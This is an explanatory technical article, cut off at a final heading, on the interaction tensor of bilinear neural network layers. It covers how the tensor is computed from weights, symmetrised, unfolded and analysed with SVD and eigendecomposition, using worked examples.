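# The interaction tensor of a bilinear neural network: how it is computed, unfolded and read

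## What is a bilinear network, and why can its weights be written as one tensor?

A bilinear network is a neural network whose layers get their nonlinearity from multiplication. Each layer multiplies its input by two weight matrices separately, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and multiplies the products by a third matrix. Most networks instead multiply by a matrix and then apply a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each resulting number. Bilinear layers interest people in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that trained networks have learned, because the three matrices of such a layer combine into a single array of numbers. This array, the interaction tensor, is computed from the weights alone and gives the exact weight of every pair of inputs for every output.

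### Why the weights of an ordinary layer are hard to read

An ordinary layer in a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. The simplest common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The activation function must be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix.

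The bend also makes the weights hard to interpret. Suppose a single ReLU unit has two inputs, a and b, and the output max(0, 2a − 3b). At a = 3 and b = 1 the output is 3, and raising a by one raises the output by two, which matches the weight of 2. At a = 0 and b = 1 the sum inside is −3, so the output is 0, and raising a by one changes nothing. The weights still determine the whole function, but nobody can tell from the 2 what a does without also knowing b, and a real layer has several hundred other inputs in place of b.

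Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, put the difficulty in general form. He rewrote the ReLU layer as

ReLU(Wx) = m(x) ⊙ (Wx),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and m(x), which he named the modifier vector, holds a 1 wherever Wx is positive and a 0 elsewhere. If m(x) had a simple description in terms of the input, the layer would have one too. The only general way to get m(x), though, is to run the input through the layer and divide what comes out of the activation function by what went in. That is circular, because the activation function was the thing in need of explanation. Listing all the cases is no way out either: a layer of 100 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ settings of m.

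Sharkey concluded that an ordinary layer builds its outputs from interactions among all the inputs at once. These interactions appear not to decompose, though he gave an argument for this and not a proof. Researchers have worked out what some ordinary MLPs do, mostly small ones trained on mathematical tasks, but they have no general procedure for doing so from the weights.

### From gates to the bilinear layer

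A gate is a vector that switches the entries of another vector on and off. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced the gated linear unit (GLU) in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*. It applies two separate linear maps to the input, passes one result through the sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1) and multiplies it entry by entry with the other. They designed it to help training, not interpretability. Training adjusts weights by passing error signals backwards through the layers, and the branch without a sigmoid gives those signals a path on which they do not shrink. They also pointed out that ReLU is a crude gate that opens or shuts depending on the sign of the number it multiplies.

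Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, used the design in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and tried several functions in place of the sigmoid. One variant, SwiGLU, is now common in large models. A gated layer needs three weight matrices where an ordinary one needs two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. Why gating helps is still unclear. Shazeer offered no explanation, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

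With one set of letters for all of them, every one of these layers has the form y = D(g ⊙ (Rx)), and they differ only in the gate g:

| Layer | Gate g |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 where Rx is positive, 0 elsewhere |
| GLU | sigmoid(Lx) |
| SwiGLU | (Lx) ⊙ sigmoid(Lx) |
| Bilinear | Lx |

The last row is what remains after dropping the gate function altogether. Dauphin and colleagues tried this too, and credited the idea to a 2007 paper by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton. The result is the bilinear layer,

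y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

with no other nonlinearity anywhere in it. In Shazeer's tests it came close to the best gated variants. Its gate, which is also its modifier vector, is a plain linear function of the input, so the circle that Sharkey described does not arise.

Each entry of the vector inside the outer brackets is a hidden unit: a product (l·x)(r·x), where l and r are matching rows of L and R. Multiplying out the brackets gives, for output i,

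yᵢ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ (Σⱼ Lₕⱼ xⱼ)(Σₖ Rₕₖ xₖ) = Σⱼ Σₖ Tᵢⱼₖ xⱼ xₖ,

where h runs over the hidden units and Tᵢⱼₖ gathers everything that multiplies the pair xⱼxₖ. So each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. A hidden unit that computes (a + b)(a − 2b), for example, computes a² − ab − 2b², and the −1 in front of ab is the same whatever a and b happen to be.

In a bilinear layer, the effect of an input a depends on another input b through a fixed coefficient specific to that pair. The values of the other inputs don't change this coefficient.

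The layer is called bilinear because, if L and R were applied to two different vectors, the output would be linear in each vector separately. Both are applied to the same x, so the output is quadratic, and doubling x quadruples y. Many layers also add constants, called biases, to Lx and Rx. Appending a 1 to the input vector lets L and R include these biases. Some pairs then consist of an input and the constant 1, so T also covers the effects of single inputs.

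### Tensors, contractions and a diagram

The numbers Tᵢⱼₖ have three indices, one more than a matrix has, so we store them in a tensor. The textbook chapter *Tensors and Their Subparts* uses "tensor" for an array with any number of indices, "mode" for each index, and "order" for the number of indices. A vector has order one, a matrix has order two, and the interaction tensor has order three, with one mode for the outputs and two for the inputs. Fixing the output index leaves a square matrix that holds the weights of all input pairs for that output.

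Building T and applying it both use contraction. Contracting two tensors means multiplying their entries for each value of an index they share, then summing over that index. Matrix multiplication is a familiar example. A tensor network represents a large tensor as several smaller ones, together with instructions for contracting them.

Physicists draw such networks following a notation that Roger Penrose published in 1971. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) brought the drawings to this field. In these drawings, a tensor is a shape with one leg per index. Joining two legs means contracting their indices, and the legs left free are the indices of the result.

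The drawing of a bilinear layer has three circles, labelled L, R and D, each with two legs because each is a matrix. L and R each have a leg for the input and a leg for the hidden units, while D has a leg for the hidden units and a leg for the output. The three hidden legs join at a single dot. The dot stands for a tensor with ones where all three of its indices agree and zeros everywhere else, so row 5 of L combines only with row 5 of R and column 5 of D. Three legs remain free, one output and two inputs, so the whole drawing represents a third-order tensor. Attaching a copy of x to each input leg leaves only the output leg free, and the result is the vector y. Barbiero (2026) stresses in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* that such diagrams also translate directly into code, through PyTorch's einsum function.

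An ordinary layer has no such drawing. ReLU is not a contraction of its input with any fixed array.

Even when T is the object of interest, it is practical to keep the network in the form of L, R and D because they take much less storage. A tensor with N modes of size d holds dᴺ numbers. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 512 hidden units, T has about 134 million entries, or one gigabyte at eight bytes each, while L, R and D together have fewer than 800,000. The gap becomes far larger with depth. The output of one bilinear layer is quadratic in the input, so adding a second layer produces products of four inputs, and the tensor for the two layers has order five.

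### Two ways to take a matrix apart

T has 134 million entries, too many to read one by one, so researchers turn it into matrices and use two standard tools to split those into simple pieces. One way to get a matrix is to choose a direction in the output space, such as the direction that raises a classifier's score for the digit 5, and contract T with it. This gives a square interaction matrix Q, and the output along that direction equals xᵀQx. Another way is to flatten the whole tensor into a wide matrix.

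The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix M as a sum σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. The vectors u have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and the same holds for the vectors v. The singular values σ are non-negative and in decreasing order. Each term measures how much of the input lies along v, multiplies that by σ, and outputs that amount of u. The sum of the first k terms is the closest approximation to M possible with k such terms, which Taylor cites as the Eckart–Young theorem.

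The eigendecomposition does a similar job for a symmetric matrix, which is a square matrix equal to its transpose (its mirror image across the diagonal). It writes Q as λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the eigenvectors v are perpendicular and have length one, and the eigenvalues λ are real numbers of either sign. The output xᵀQx becomes a sum of squares, λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …, with no cross terms. For instance, the product ab becomes ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)², so its matrix has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Interaction matrices computed from the weights are not always symmetric, but averaging each one with its transpose makes it symmetric without changing the output.

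### How the method arose

Machine learning had long used tensor decompositions, mostly on data. Sharkey proposed using the tensor form of a bilinear layer for interpretability in a note of May 2023. He wanted to fill a gap in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues expanded small transformers into sums of paths that can be read separately. Their expansion covered only the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. It left out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard language model, because their activation functions can't be expanded this way. Sharkey showed that bilinear layers fit into the same expansion and wrote it out for a one-layer transformer. The note is theoretical and contains no experiments on trained networks.

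The first such experiments followed in June 2024, when Pearce, Dooms and Rigg used the eigendecomposition to analyze trained bilinear layers in *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024). They studied small classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing images, and reported preliminary results on a small language model. With José Oramas and Sharkey, they expanded the work into *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. More recent work has extended from single layers to whole networks. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) computes how similar two models are from their tensors alone.

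### Weight-based and activation-based methods

The term "weight-based" in these titles contrasts with the approach of most current interpretability research, which is to run a model on a large dataset, record its activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes each input) and look for patterns in them. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to write each recorded activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of those directions correspond to something a person can name.

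Pearce and colleagues object to this approach because a dictionary shows which features are present in an activation, but not how the layer's weights produced them or what they do later in the network. Another objection is that a pattern that never occurs in the dataset cannot turn up in the record. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues built such a case by training an image classifier to answer "9" when a picture was stamped with a small black diamond. Comparing the model's outputs on clean pictures before and after that training does not expose the change, but comparing the tensors does, because a tensor describes the layer's response to every possible input, including stamped pictures.

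T treats all pairs of inputs alike, and the weights alone do not show which pairs constantly occur together and which never do. In the digit classifiers of June 2024, models trained without regularisation (measures against overfitting) had eigenvectors with large values near the edges of the image, where there is almost never any ink. These eigenvectors help show whether a model has overfitted, but they are misleading about how it recognises an ordinary 5. Sharkey noted from the start that the directions that matter in a layer's output depend on the inputs as well as the weights, and suggested using the data distribution to help choose the directions.

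The method also requires a bilinear architecture, and most language models in use are not bilinear. Its developers have not always relied on weights alone. For language models, Pearce and his co-authors took the input and output directions from sparse autoencoders, then used the tensor to work out how the input features combine into the output features. The interaction weights in that setting are exact, but the features they connect come from a dataset.

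## How is the interaction tensor computed from the weights?

So far Tᵢⱼₖ has been a name for everything that multiplies the pair xⱼxₖ in output i. To get a formula for it, start with a single hidden unit h, which multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs:

(Σⱼ Lₕⱼ xⱼ)(Σₖ Rₕₖ xₖ) = Σⱼ Σₖ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ xⱼ xₖ.

The sums need different index letters because every term in the first bracket meets every term in the second. With d inputs this makes d² products, and the weight of xⱼxₖ among them is LₕⱼRₕₖ. Output i then adds up the hidden units with the weights Dᵢₕ:

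yᵢ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ Σⱼ Σₖ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ xⱼ xₖ = Σⱼ Σₖ (Σₕ Dᵢₕ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ) xⱼ xₖ.

The second step only changes the order of the sums. The expression in brackets no longer contains x, so it is a constant, and this constant is the entry of the tensor:

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ.

Sharkey derived this formula for a layer without D, where every hidden unit is an output and the sum over h disappears. Pearce and colleagues usually multiply D in, as here. In PyTorch, one call to einsum with the index pattern "ih,hj,hk->ijk" computes the whole tensor.

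Fixing output i in the formula gives that output's slice of the tensor, a square matrix Tᵢ = Lᵀ diag(Dᵢ) R, where diag(Dᵢ) has row i of D on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For an arbitrary output direction u, the interaction matrix is Q = Lᵀ diag(Dᵀu) R, which takes two ordinary matrix multiplications. Fixing a pair of inputs j and k instead gives a vector with one weight per output, equal to D times the entrywise product of column j of L and column k of R.

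Contracting T with two copies of x gives the layer's output, but not every three-way array of weights is used this way. For example, the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that the three matrices of any gated layer, bilinear or not, fit into an array of size 3 × inputs × hidden units. The first index of that array only records which matrix an entry came from, and the network never sums over it when it runs.

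### A network with two inputs

A small network shows all the steps. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and its weights, written row by row, are

L = R = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], D = [[1/4, −1/4], [1/2, 1/2]].

Because L and R are equal, each hidden unit is a square. The first computes (x₁ + x₂)² and the second (x₁ − x₂)². The outputs are

y₁ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁x₂,

y₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂².

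A reader who saw only the weights might not guess that the first output is a plain product, since neither hidden unit computes one. The tensor makes it visible. For the weight of the pair x₁x₂ in the first output, the formula gives

T₁₁₂ = D₁₁L₁₁R₁₂ + D₁₂L₂₁R₂₂ = ¼·1·1 + (−¼)·1·(−1) = ½.

The other seven entries follow in the same way, and the two slices are

T₁ = [[0, 1/2], [1/2, 0]], T₂ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

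The product x₁x₂ has weight ½ twice, once as x₁x₂ and once as x₂x₁, for a total of 1. The second slice is the identity matrix, which weights each square by 1 and has no cross terms.

To check T against the network, take x = (3, 1). In a forward pass (running x through the layer), Lx and Rx are both (4, 2), and their entrywise product is (16, 4). Multiplying by D gives y₁ = 4 − 1 = 3 and y₂ = 8 + 2 = 10. Using T gives the same outputs, y₁ = ½·3·1 + ½·1·3 = 3 and y₂ = 3² + 1² = 10.

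### One term per hidden unit

The formula for T is a sum over hidden units, and each term in it is as simple as a tensor can be. Let dₕ be column h of D, and let lₕ and rₕ be row h of L and of R. The outer product dₕ ⊗ lₕ ⊗ rₕ is the tensor whose entry at position i, j, k is the product of entry i of the first vector, entry j of the second and entry k of the third. Then

T = Σₕ dₕ ⊗ lₕ ⊗ rₕ.

A sum of this form is a canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition, which the review *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) describes as the natural generalisation of writing a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. The weights of a bilinear layer are therefore already a decomposition of its tensor, with one term per hidden unit. *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) gives the three vectors in each term different roles: one detects an input feature, another reads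 a value, and the third writes the result to the output. In a bilinear layer the first two roles are interchangeable, because neither factor passes through a gate function.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this a rank-r CP decomposition, where r is the number of hidden units. This number is an upper bound on the CP rank of T, which is the smallest number of terms that can sum to T. For example, if two hidden units have the same vectors l and r, their terms merge into one whose d vector is the sum of the original two, so the layer could compute the same function with one fewer unit.

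### Making the two input modes symmetric

T as computed so far contains an arbitrary choice. A layer with a single hidden unit, where l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), computes x₁x₂ and has the slice [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. Swapping l and r moves the 1 to the opposite corner without changing the layer's output, because the output depends on the two off-diagonal entries only through their sum.

Symmetrisation removes the choice by giving each of the two entries half of the sum. In terms of the weights,

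Tˢʸᵐᵢⱼₖ = ½(Tᵢⱼₖ + Tᵢₖⱼ) = ½ Σₕ Dᵢₕ (LₕⱼRₕₖ + RₕⱼLₕₖ).

This discards the antisymmetric part of the tensor, Aᵢⱼₖ = ½(Tᵢⱼₖ − Tᵢₖⱼ), which changes sign when j and k swap places. To see that the output loses nothing, call the contribution of the antisymmetric part s:

s = Σⱼ Σₖ Aᵢⱼₖ xⱼxₖ.

The antisymmetric part A contributes s = Σⱼ Σₖ Aᵢⱼₖ xⱼxₖ to output i. Both indices run over all the inputs, so swapping the names j and k doesn't change the sum, and s = Σⱼ Σₖ Aᵢₖⱼ xₖxⱼ. Since Aᵢₖⱼ = −Aᵢⱼₖ and xₖxⱼ = xⱼxₖ, this gives s = −s, so s = 0 for every x and every output. The proof requires both input modes to receive the same vector, as they always do in a bilinear layer. If the vectors differed, the antisymmetric part could affect the output.

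After symmetrisation the tensor and the function determine each other. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive this from a classical result called polarisation, and for a layer without biases it is easy to carry out by hand. Let eⱼ be the input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The output at eⱼ is the weight of xⱼ², and the cross terms come from

Tˢʸᵐᵢⱼₖ = ½[yᵢ(eⱼ + eₖ) − yᵢ(eⱼ) − yᵢ(eₖ)] for j ≠ k.

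The example network returns (0, 1) for the input (1, 0), (0, 1) for the input (0, 1), and (1, 2) for the input (1, 1). The cross term is therefore ½(1 − 0 − 0) = ½ in the first slice and ½(2 − 1 − 1) = 0 in the second, which agrees with the tensor computed from the weights. Someone who could run the layer on any input but could not see L, R and D would find the same symmetrised tensor. For this reason, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues hold that comparing two layers by their tensors makes sense only after symmetrisation. Two layers with different weights can have the same symmetrised tensor, in which case they compute the same function.

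Each entry of the symmetric tensor is also half a second derivative, since the second derivative of yᵢ with respect to xⱼ and xₖ is 2Tˢʸᵐᵢⱼₖ for every input. The first derivative with respect to xⱼ, which measures how sensitive yᵢ is to a small change in xⱼ, is 2 Σₖ Tˢʸᵐᵢⱼₖ xₖ. In the example, the first output is the product x₁x₂, and this formula gives its derivative with respect to x₁ as 2·½·x₂ = x₂.

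From here on, T means the symmetrised tensor unless otherwise stated. In the example, the symmetrised and unsymmetrised tensors are the same because L = R makes every term symmetric.

It is also possible to symmetrise a layer without computing T, by turning each hidden unit into a difference of two squares:

(l·x)(r·x) = ¼((l + r)·x)² − ¼((l − r)·x)².

The new layer has L = R and twice as many hidden units. For the single unit that computes x₁x₂, the identity gives the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) with output weights ¼ and −¼, which is how the example network computes its first output. The software documentation page *Bilinear* includes code for this conversion, but it scales D by ½ instead of ¼, so the new layer's outputs are twice as large as they should be.

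The doubling is sometimes necessary. Arefin and colleagues proved that if the symmetric matrix of a single quadratic output has n₊ positive and n₋ negative eigenvalues, a layer with L = R needs n₊ + n₋ hidden units, one for each square. They also proved that if L and R may differ, the larger of n₊ and n₋ is enough, because one product can supply both a positive and a negative square. The product x₁x₂ has one eigenvalue of each sign, so it needs two units when L = R and one when they may differ. The sum x₁² + x₂² needs two in both cases. Arefin and colleagues also trained layers of different sizes on quadratic functions of eight inputs, with six combinations of n₊ and n₋. With one unit too few, the error stayed close to the variance of the target, which is about the error of a constant guess. With the predicted number, it fell to machine precision.

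### Biases

If a layer adds a vector b to Lx and another vector c to Rx, the 1 appended to the input turns b into an extra column of L, and c into an extra column of R:

L′ = [L, b], R′ = [R, c], x′ = (x, 1).

Then L′x′ = Lx + b and R′x′ = Rx + c, and the formula for T applies unchanged, with one more input than before. Multiplying out shows what the biases contribute:

(Lx + b) ⊙ (Rx + c) = (Lx) ⊙ (Rx) + c ⊙ (Lx) + b ⊙ (Rx) + b ⊙ c.

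In a bilinear layer, each bias shifts its own factor and also multiplies the other, so the two biases add linear terms and a constant to the output. In an ordinary layer, a bias only shifts the input to the activation function.

For example, a hidden unit with a single input x might compute (x + 1)(x + 3) = x² + 4x + 3. Its extended rows are (1, 1) and (1, 3), and their outer product is [[1, 3], [1, 3]], which symmetrises to [[1, 2], [2, 3]]. The top left entry is the coefficient of x², the two off-diagonal entries add up to the coefficient of x, which is 4, and the bottom right entry is the constant term.

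The formula in Pearce and colleagues' later, better-known paper has a misprint that puts the second bias into both matrices. Their first paper correctly gives each matrix its own bias. With the misprint, the unit above would become (x + 3)² = x² + 6x + 9.

The formula limits a layer without biases to functions that give the same output for x and −x and equal 0 at x = 0. Pearce and colleagues still left biases out of most experiments because doing so did not hurt performance. The exception was a classifier that decided whether an image was similar enough to a target, where biases helped a great deal because the decision needs a threshold. They also found that training often doesn't use the extra flexibility, and that the network instead learns a quadratic regularity in the data where a learned constant would have been simpler.

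The appended 1 also lets the tensor include a bias added after D and a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. The bias goes into the entry for the pair (1, 1). The residual connection consists of linear terms, each the product of an input and the constant 1. The *Bilinear* documentation recommends making the conversion only after training, because the odd extra dimension slows down graphics processors.

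### From pixels to class scores

The input x of a bilinear layer is rarely something a person can look at. In the digit classifiers of Pearce and colleagues, a matrix E, the embedding, first turns the 784 pixel values p of an image into x. After the layer, another matrix U, the unembedding, turns y into ten scores, one per digit. These scores are the logits z. Neither matrix involves any nonlinearity, so both merge with the weights next to them:

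z = UD((LEp) ⊙ (REp)).

Replacing L by LE, R by RE and D by UD in the formula for T gives a tensor that maps pairs of pixels directly to digits. It has 10 × 784 × 784 entries, about 6.1 million, and each is the weight of one pair of pixels for one digit. The same substitution works with any other set of directions, including feature directions from a sparse autoencoder.

Whether to multiply in a matrix before or after the eigendecomposition is partly a choice. Pearce and colleagues multiplied in only U before decomposing, then used E to turn the eigenvectors into pictures. The resulting sum of squares is exact, but eigenvectors that are perpendicular in the space of x are generally not perpendicular as pictures. Multiplying in E before decomposing would give different but equally exact pictures.

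Nonlinear steps cannot be merged into the tensor T. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its own size, and no fixed matrix can do that. If a normalisation layer sits between the embedding and the bilinear layer, T still describes the bilinear layer exactly, but in terms of the normalised input. Pearce and colleagues left normalisation out of their first image classifiers to keep the analysis simple.

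### Removing what all classes share

Classifiers usually turn their logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class i the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ). Adding the same number s to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(s), which cancels, even if s depends on the input. So any part of T that is the same in every class's slice has no effect on the predictions.

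To remove it, subtract the mean over the C classes from each slice:

T̃ᵢⱼₖ = Tᵢⱼₖ − (1/C) Σₘ Tₘⱼₖ.

Subtracting the average row of U from every row before multiplying has the same effect and takes far less computation. The slices then add up to zero.

Suppose the two outputs of the example network were the logits of two classes. The mean of their slices is [[1/2, 1/4], [1/4, 1/2]]. Subtracting it from each slice leaves [[−1/2, 1/4], [1/4, −1/2]] for the first class and the same matrix with opposite signs for the second. This changes the logits at x = (3, 1) from 3 and 10 to −3.5 and 3.5. Their difference is still 7, so the probabilities do not change.

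With two classes, only the difference between the slices matters, so Pearce and colleagues decomposed the single direction "True minus False" in the yes-or-no classifier. Subtracting the mean would be a mistake for a network whose output values themselves matter. In the example as first given, it would lose both outputs, x₁x₂ and x₁² + x₂².

In their first paper, Pearce and colleagues wanted to know what makes a small language model predict the word "swim". The eigenvectors for the "swim" logit mostly reflected grammar that would suit any verb, so the researchers subtracted the average unembedding of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb". The remaining eigenvectors responded to things like aquatic animals. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary changes no probability, but subtracting the mean over nine verbs isolates what favours "swim" over those verbs in particular, so the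 result depends on which verbs are on the list.

### How much room the tensor takes

The earlier count for a width of 512 assumed as many hidden units as inputs. Transformers commonly have four times as many, and at width d the matrices L, R and D then have 12d² entries together, against d³ in T. The tensor is therefore larger than the weights as soon as d exceeds 12, and the gap widens in proportion to d. At 32 bits, or four bytes, per entry:

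| Width d | Entries in T | Storage for T | Entries in L, R and D | Storage for L, R and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 134 million | 0.54 GB | 3.1 million | 0.013 GB |
| 4,096 | 69 billion | 275 GB | 201 million | 0.81 GB |

Pearce and colleagues trained a language model of the smaller width on children's stories, and its tensor fits easily in a laptop's memory. The wider layer's tensor is too large for most single graphics processors. Storing only one of the equal entries Tᵢⱼₖ and Tᵢₖⱼ helps a little, reducing its size from 275 GB to about 137 GB.

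Multiplying in the embedding and unembedding can shrink the tensor or enlarge it. A digit classifier has only ten outputs, so its tensor becomes smaller. The story model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words and pieces of words), so a tensor that maps pairs of tokens to tokens would have 69 billion entries, 512 times as many as the layer's own tensor.

Running the network with T would also take far more computation than using the three matrices. At width 4,096, contracting T with an input takes at least 69 billion multiplications, compared with about 201 million for the matrices. Software for these layers therefore computes only the parts of T that a user requests. At that width, the interaction matrix for one output direction has 16.8 million entries and needs 67 MB. Decomposing the whole tensor doesn't require storing it either, because its singular vectors can be computed from L, R and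 D.

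## What does unfolding the tensor into a matrix reveal?

Unfolding rearranges all the entries of T into one wide matrix, and the SVD of that matrix gives a list of directions in order of strength. These directions are computed from the weights alone. By contrast, contracting T with an output direction requires someone to choose that direction, and the resulting matrix describes only that one.

### Three ways to flatten the tensor

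A third-order tensor has three mode unfoldings, one for each index. The chosen index numbers the rows, and each combination of the other two gets a column. For a layer with n outputs and d inputs, the entry Tᵢⱼₖ goes to these positions:

| Unfolding | Row | Column | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₍₁₎ | i (output) | (j − 1)d + k | n × d² |
| T₍₂₎ | j (input) | (i − 1)d + k | d × nd |
| T₍₃₎ | k (input) | (i − 1)d + j | d × nd |

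Row i of T₍₁₎ is the slice Tᵢ with its rows laid end to end. T₍₂₎ is the slices placed side by side, and T₍₃₎ is their transposes placed side by side. Symmetrising the slices makes each one equal to its transpose, so T₍₂₎ and T₍₃₎ become the same matrix. That leaves two unfoldings to study, the output unfolding T₍₁₎ and the input unfolding T₍₂₎.

Without symmetrisation, the arbitrary order of l and r can make T₍₂₎ and T₍₃₎ differ. For the single unit with l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), the only non-zero entry is in the row for x₁ in T₍₂₎ but in the row for x₂ in T₍₃₎.

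Papers differ on the order of the columns. *A Multilinear Singular Value Decomposition* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, 2000) cycles through the indices, while the table follows the order used in *A Tight Lower Bound for the Approximation Guarantee* (Fahrbach and Ghadiri, 2025). Changing the order doesn't affect the singular values or the left singular vectors, but it reorders the entries of the right singular vectors. Turning a right singular vector back into a square matrix therefore requires knowing which order was used.

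The two-input example network computes y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁² + x₂². Its unfoldings are

T₍₁₎ = [[0, 1/2, 1/2, 0], [1, 0, 0, 1]],

T₍₂₎ = [[0, 1/2, 1, 0], [1/2, 0, 0, 1]].

The matrices contain the same eight numbers but have different singular values, so the choice of matrix matters. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, faced the same choice for convolutional layers, which slide a set of small filters across an image. One matrix has a row for each filter. Another repeats every filter at every position in the image and is far larger. Both produce the same outputs, but their singular values mean different things. Praggastis and colleagues chose the smaller matrix because its singular vectors describe patterns within the patch that a filter covers, and the layer applies the same filters to every patch.

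### What the output unfolding shows

The SVD writes the output unfolding as

T₍₁₎ = σ₁u₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂q₂ᵀ + ….

A left singular vector uₐ has one entry per output, so it is a direction in the output space, a pattern of outputs that rise and fall together. A right singular vector qₐ has d² entries, one for each pair of inputs. Cutting it into d pieces of length d and stacking them as rows gives a square matrix Qₐ. This is an interaction matrix, and it is symmetric because it is a weighted sum of the symmetric slices. The output of the layer becomes

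y = σ₁(xᵀQ₁x)u₁ + σ₂(xᵀQ₂x)u₂ + ….

Each term computes one number from the input, multiplies it by σₐ and adds that amount of uₐ to the output.

Contracting T with uₐ gives σₐQₐ, the interaction matrix for the direction uₐ. The squared entries of Qₐ add up to one, so σₐ is the Frobenius norm of the interaction matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The interaction matrix for u₁ has the largest norm of any direction, and the one for u₂ has the largest norm among directions perpendicular to u₁.

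Pearce and colleagues proposed this recipe in their first paper: flatten the two input modes, take an ordinary SVD, and then split each Qₐ into eigenvectors, as the next section explains. For the example network, the SVD gives two terms:

| Singular value | Left vector | Right vector as a matrix | What the term computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.414 | (0, 1) | [[0.707, 0], [0, 0.707]] | x₁² + x₂², added to y₂ |
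| 0.707 | (1, 0) | [[0, 0.707], [0.707, 0]] | x₁x₂, added to y₁ |

The unfolding separates the two outputs because their slices are already perpendicular, meaning that their entrywise products sum to zero. It is more informative when a layer mixes its outputs. For example, if a layer returns x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂ and x₁² + x₂² − x₁x₂, the output unfolding has singular values 2 and 1, with left vectors proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The right vectors are the same two matrices as in the table, so the SVD recovers the sum of squares and the product that both outputs combine.

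This works only because the two combinations, a sum and a difference, are perpendicular. If the layer returned x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂ and x₁² + x₂², the strongest right vector would contain both the squares and the product. The SVD always returns perpendicular directions, even when the layer's useful quantities enter its outputs along directions that aren't perpendicular.

The order of the terms also depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying the first row of D by four would turn y₁ into 4x₁x₂ and raise its singular value to 2.83, moving it to first place. A large singular value therefore indicates large weights, but it doesn't measure how often those weights are used on the data, which a later section covers.

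### The input unfolding and equal singular values

The left singular vectors of the input unfolding are directions in the input space. A direction's singular value measures the total strength of its interactions across all outputs and all the inputs it could pair with. A direction with singular value zero has no effect on any output.

For the example network, multiplying T₍₂₎ by its own transpose gives

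T₍₂₎T₍₂₎ᵀ = [[1.25, 0], [0, 1.25]].

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the squared singular values of T₍₂₎, so both singular values are √1.25, or about 1.118. Equal singular values are called degenerate. De Lathauwer and colleagues showed that singular vectors with the same singular value can be replaced by any rotation of those vectors. Here the two vectors span the whole input space, so every direction in it is equally strong. A program will still return two specific vectors, perhaps (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the choice depends on its algorithm.

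This tie comes from the symmetry of the task. Swapping x₁ and x₂ changes neither output, and flipping the sign of x₁ only flips the sign of y₁. If such an operation turns one input direction into another, the two must be equally strong. Other tasks with a symmetry, such as modular addition, should also produce ties.

Exact ties are fragile, and near-ties cause trouble of their own. Suppose training leaves a small error in the second output of the example:

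- If the weight of x₁² is 1.01 instead of 1, the singular values are 1.127 and 1.118, and the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- If the output contains an extra 0.02x₁x₂ instead, the singular values are 1.127 and 1.109, and the directions are proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1).

An error of one or two per cent is enough to switch the singular vectors between two sets of directions 45 degrees apart. When singular values are this close, only the subspace that the vectors span together is informative, not the individual vectors. Even without a tie, each singular vector's sign is arbitrary, because negating both uₐ and qₐ leaves their product unchanged.

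Whether a tie exists can also depend on which outputs matter. This network has no preferred input directions when both outputs matter, but it has two when only their difference does, as with class logits. In that case, one would first subtract the mean slice. The two slices are then negatives of each other, so the output unfolding has a single non-zero singular value. The input unfolding has singular values 1.061 and 0.354, for the directions proportional to (1, −1) and (1, 1). These values differ because the difference between the logits is ¾(x₁ − x₂)² + ¼(x₁ + x₂)², which gives (x₁ − x₂)² three times as much weight as (x₁ + x₂)².

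### Multilinear rank and the number of hidden units

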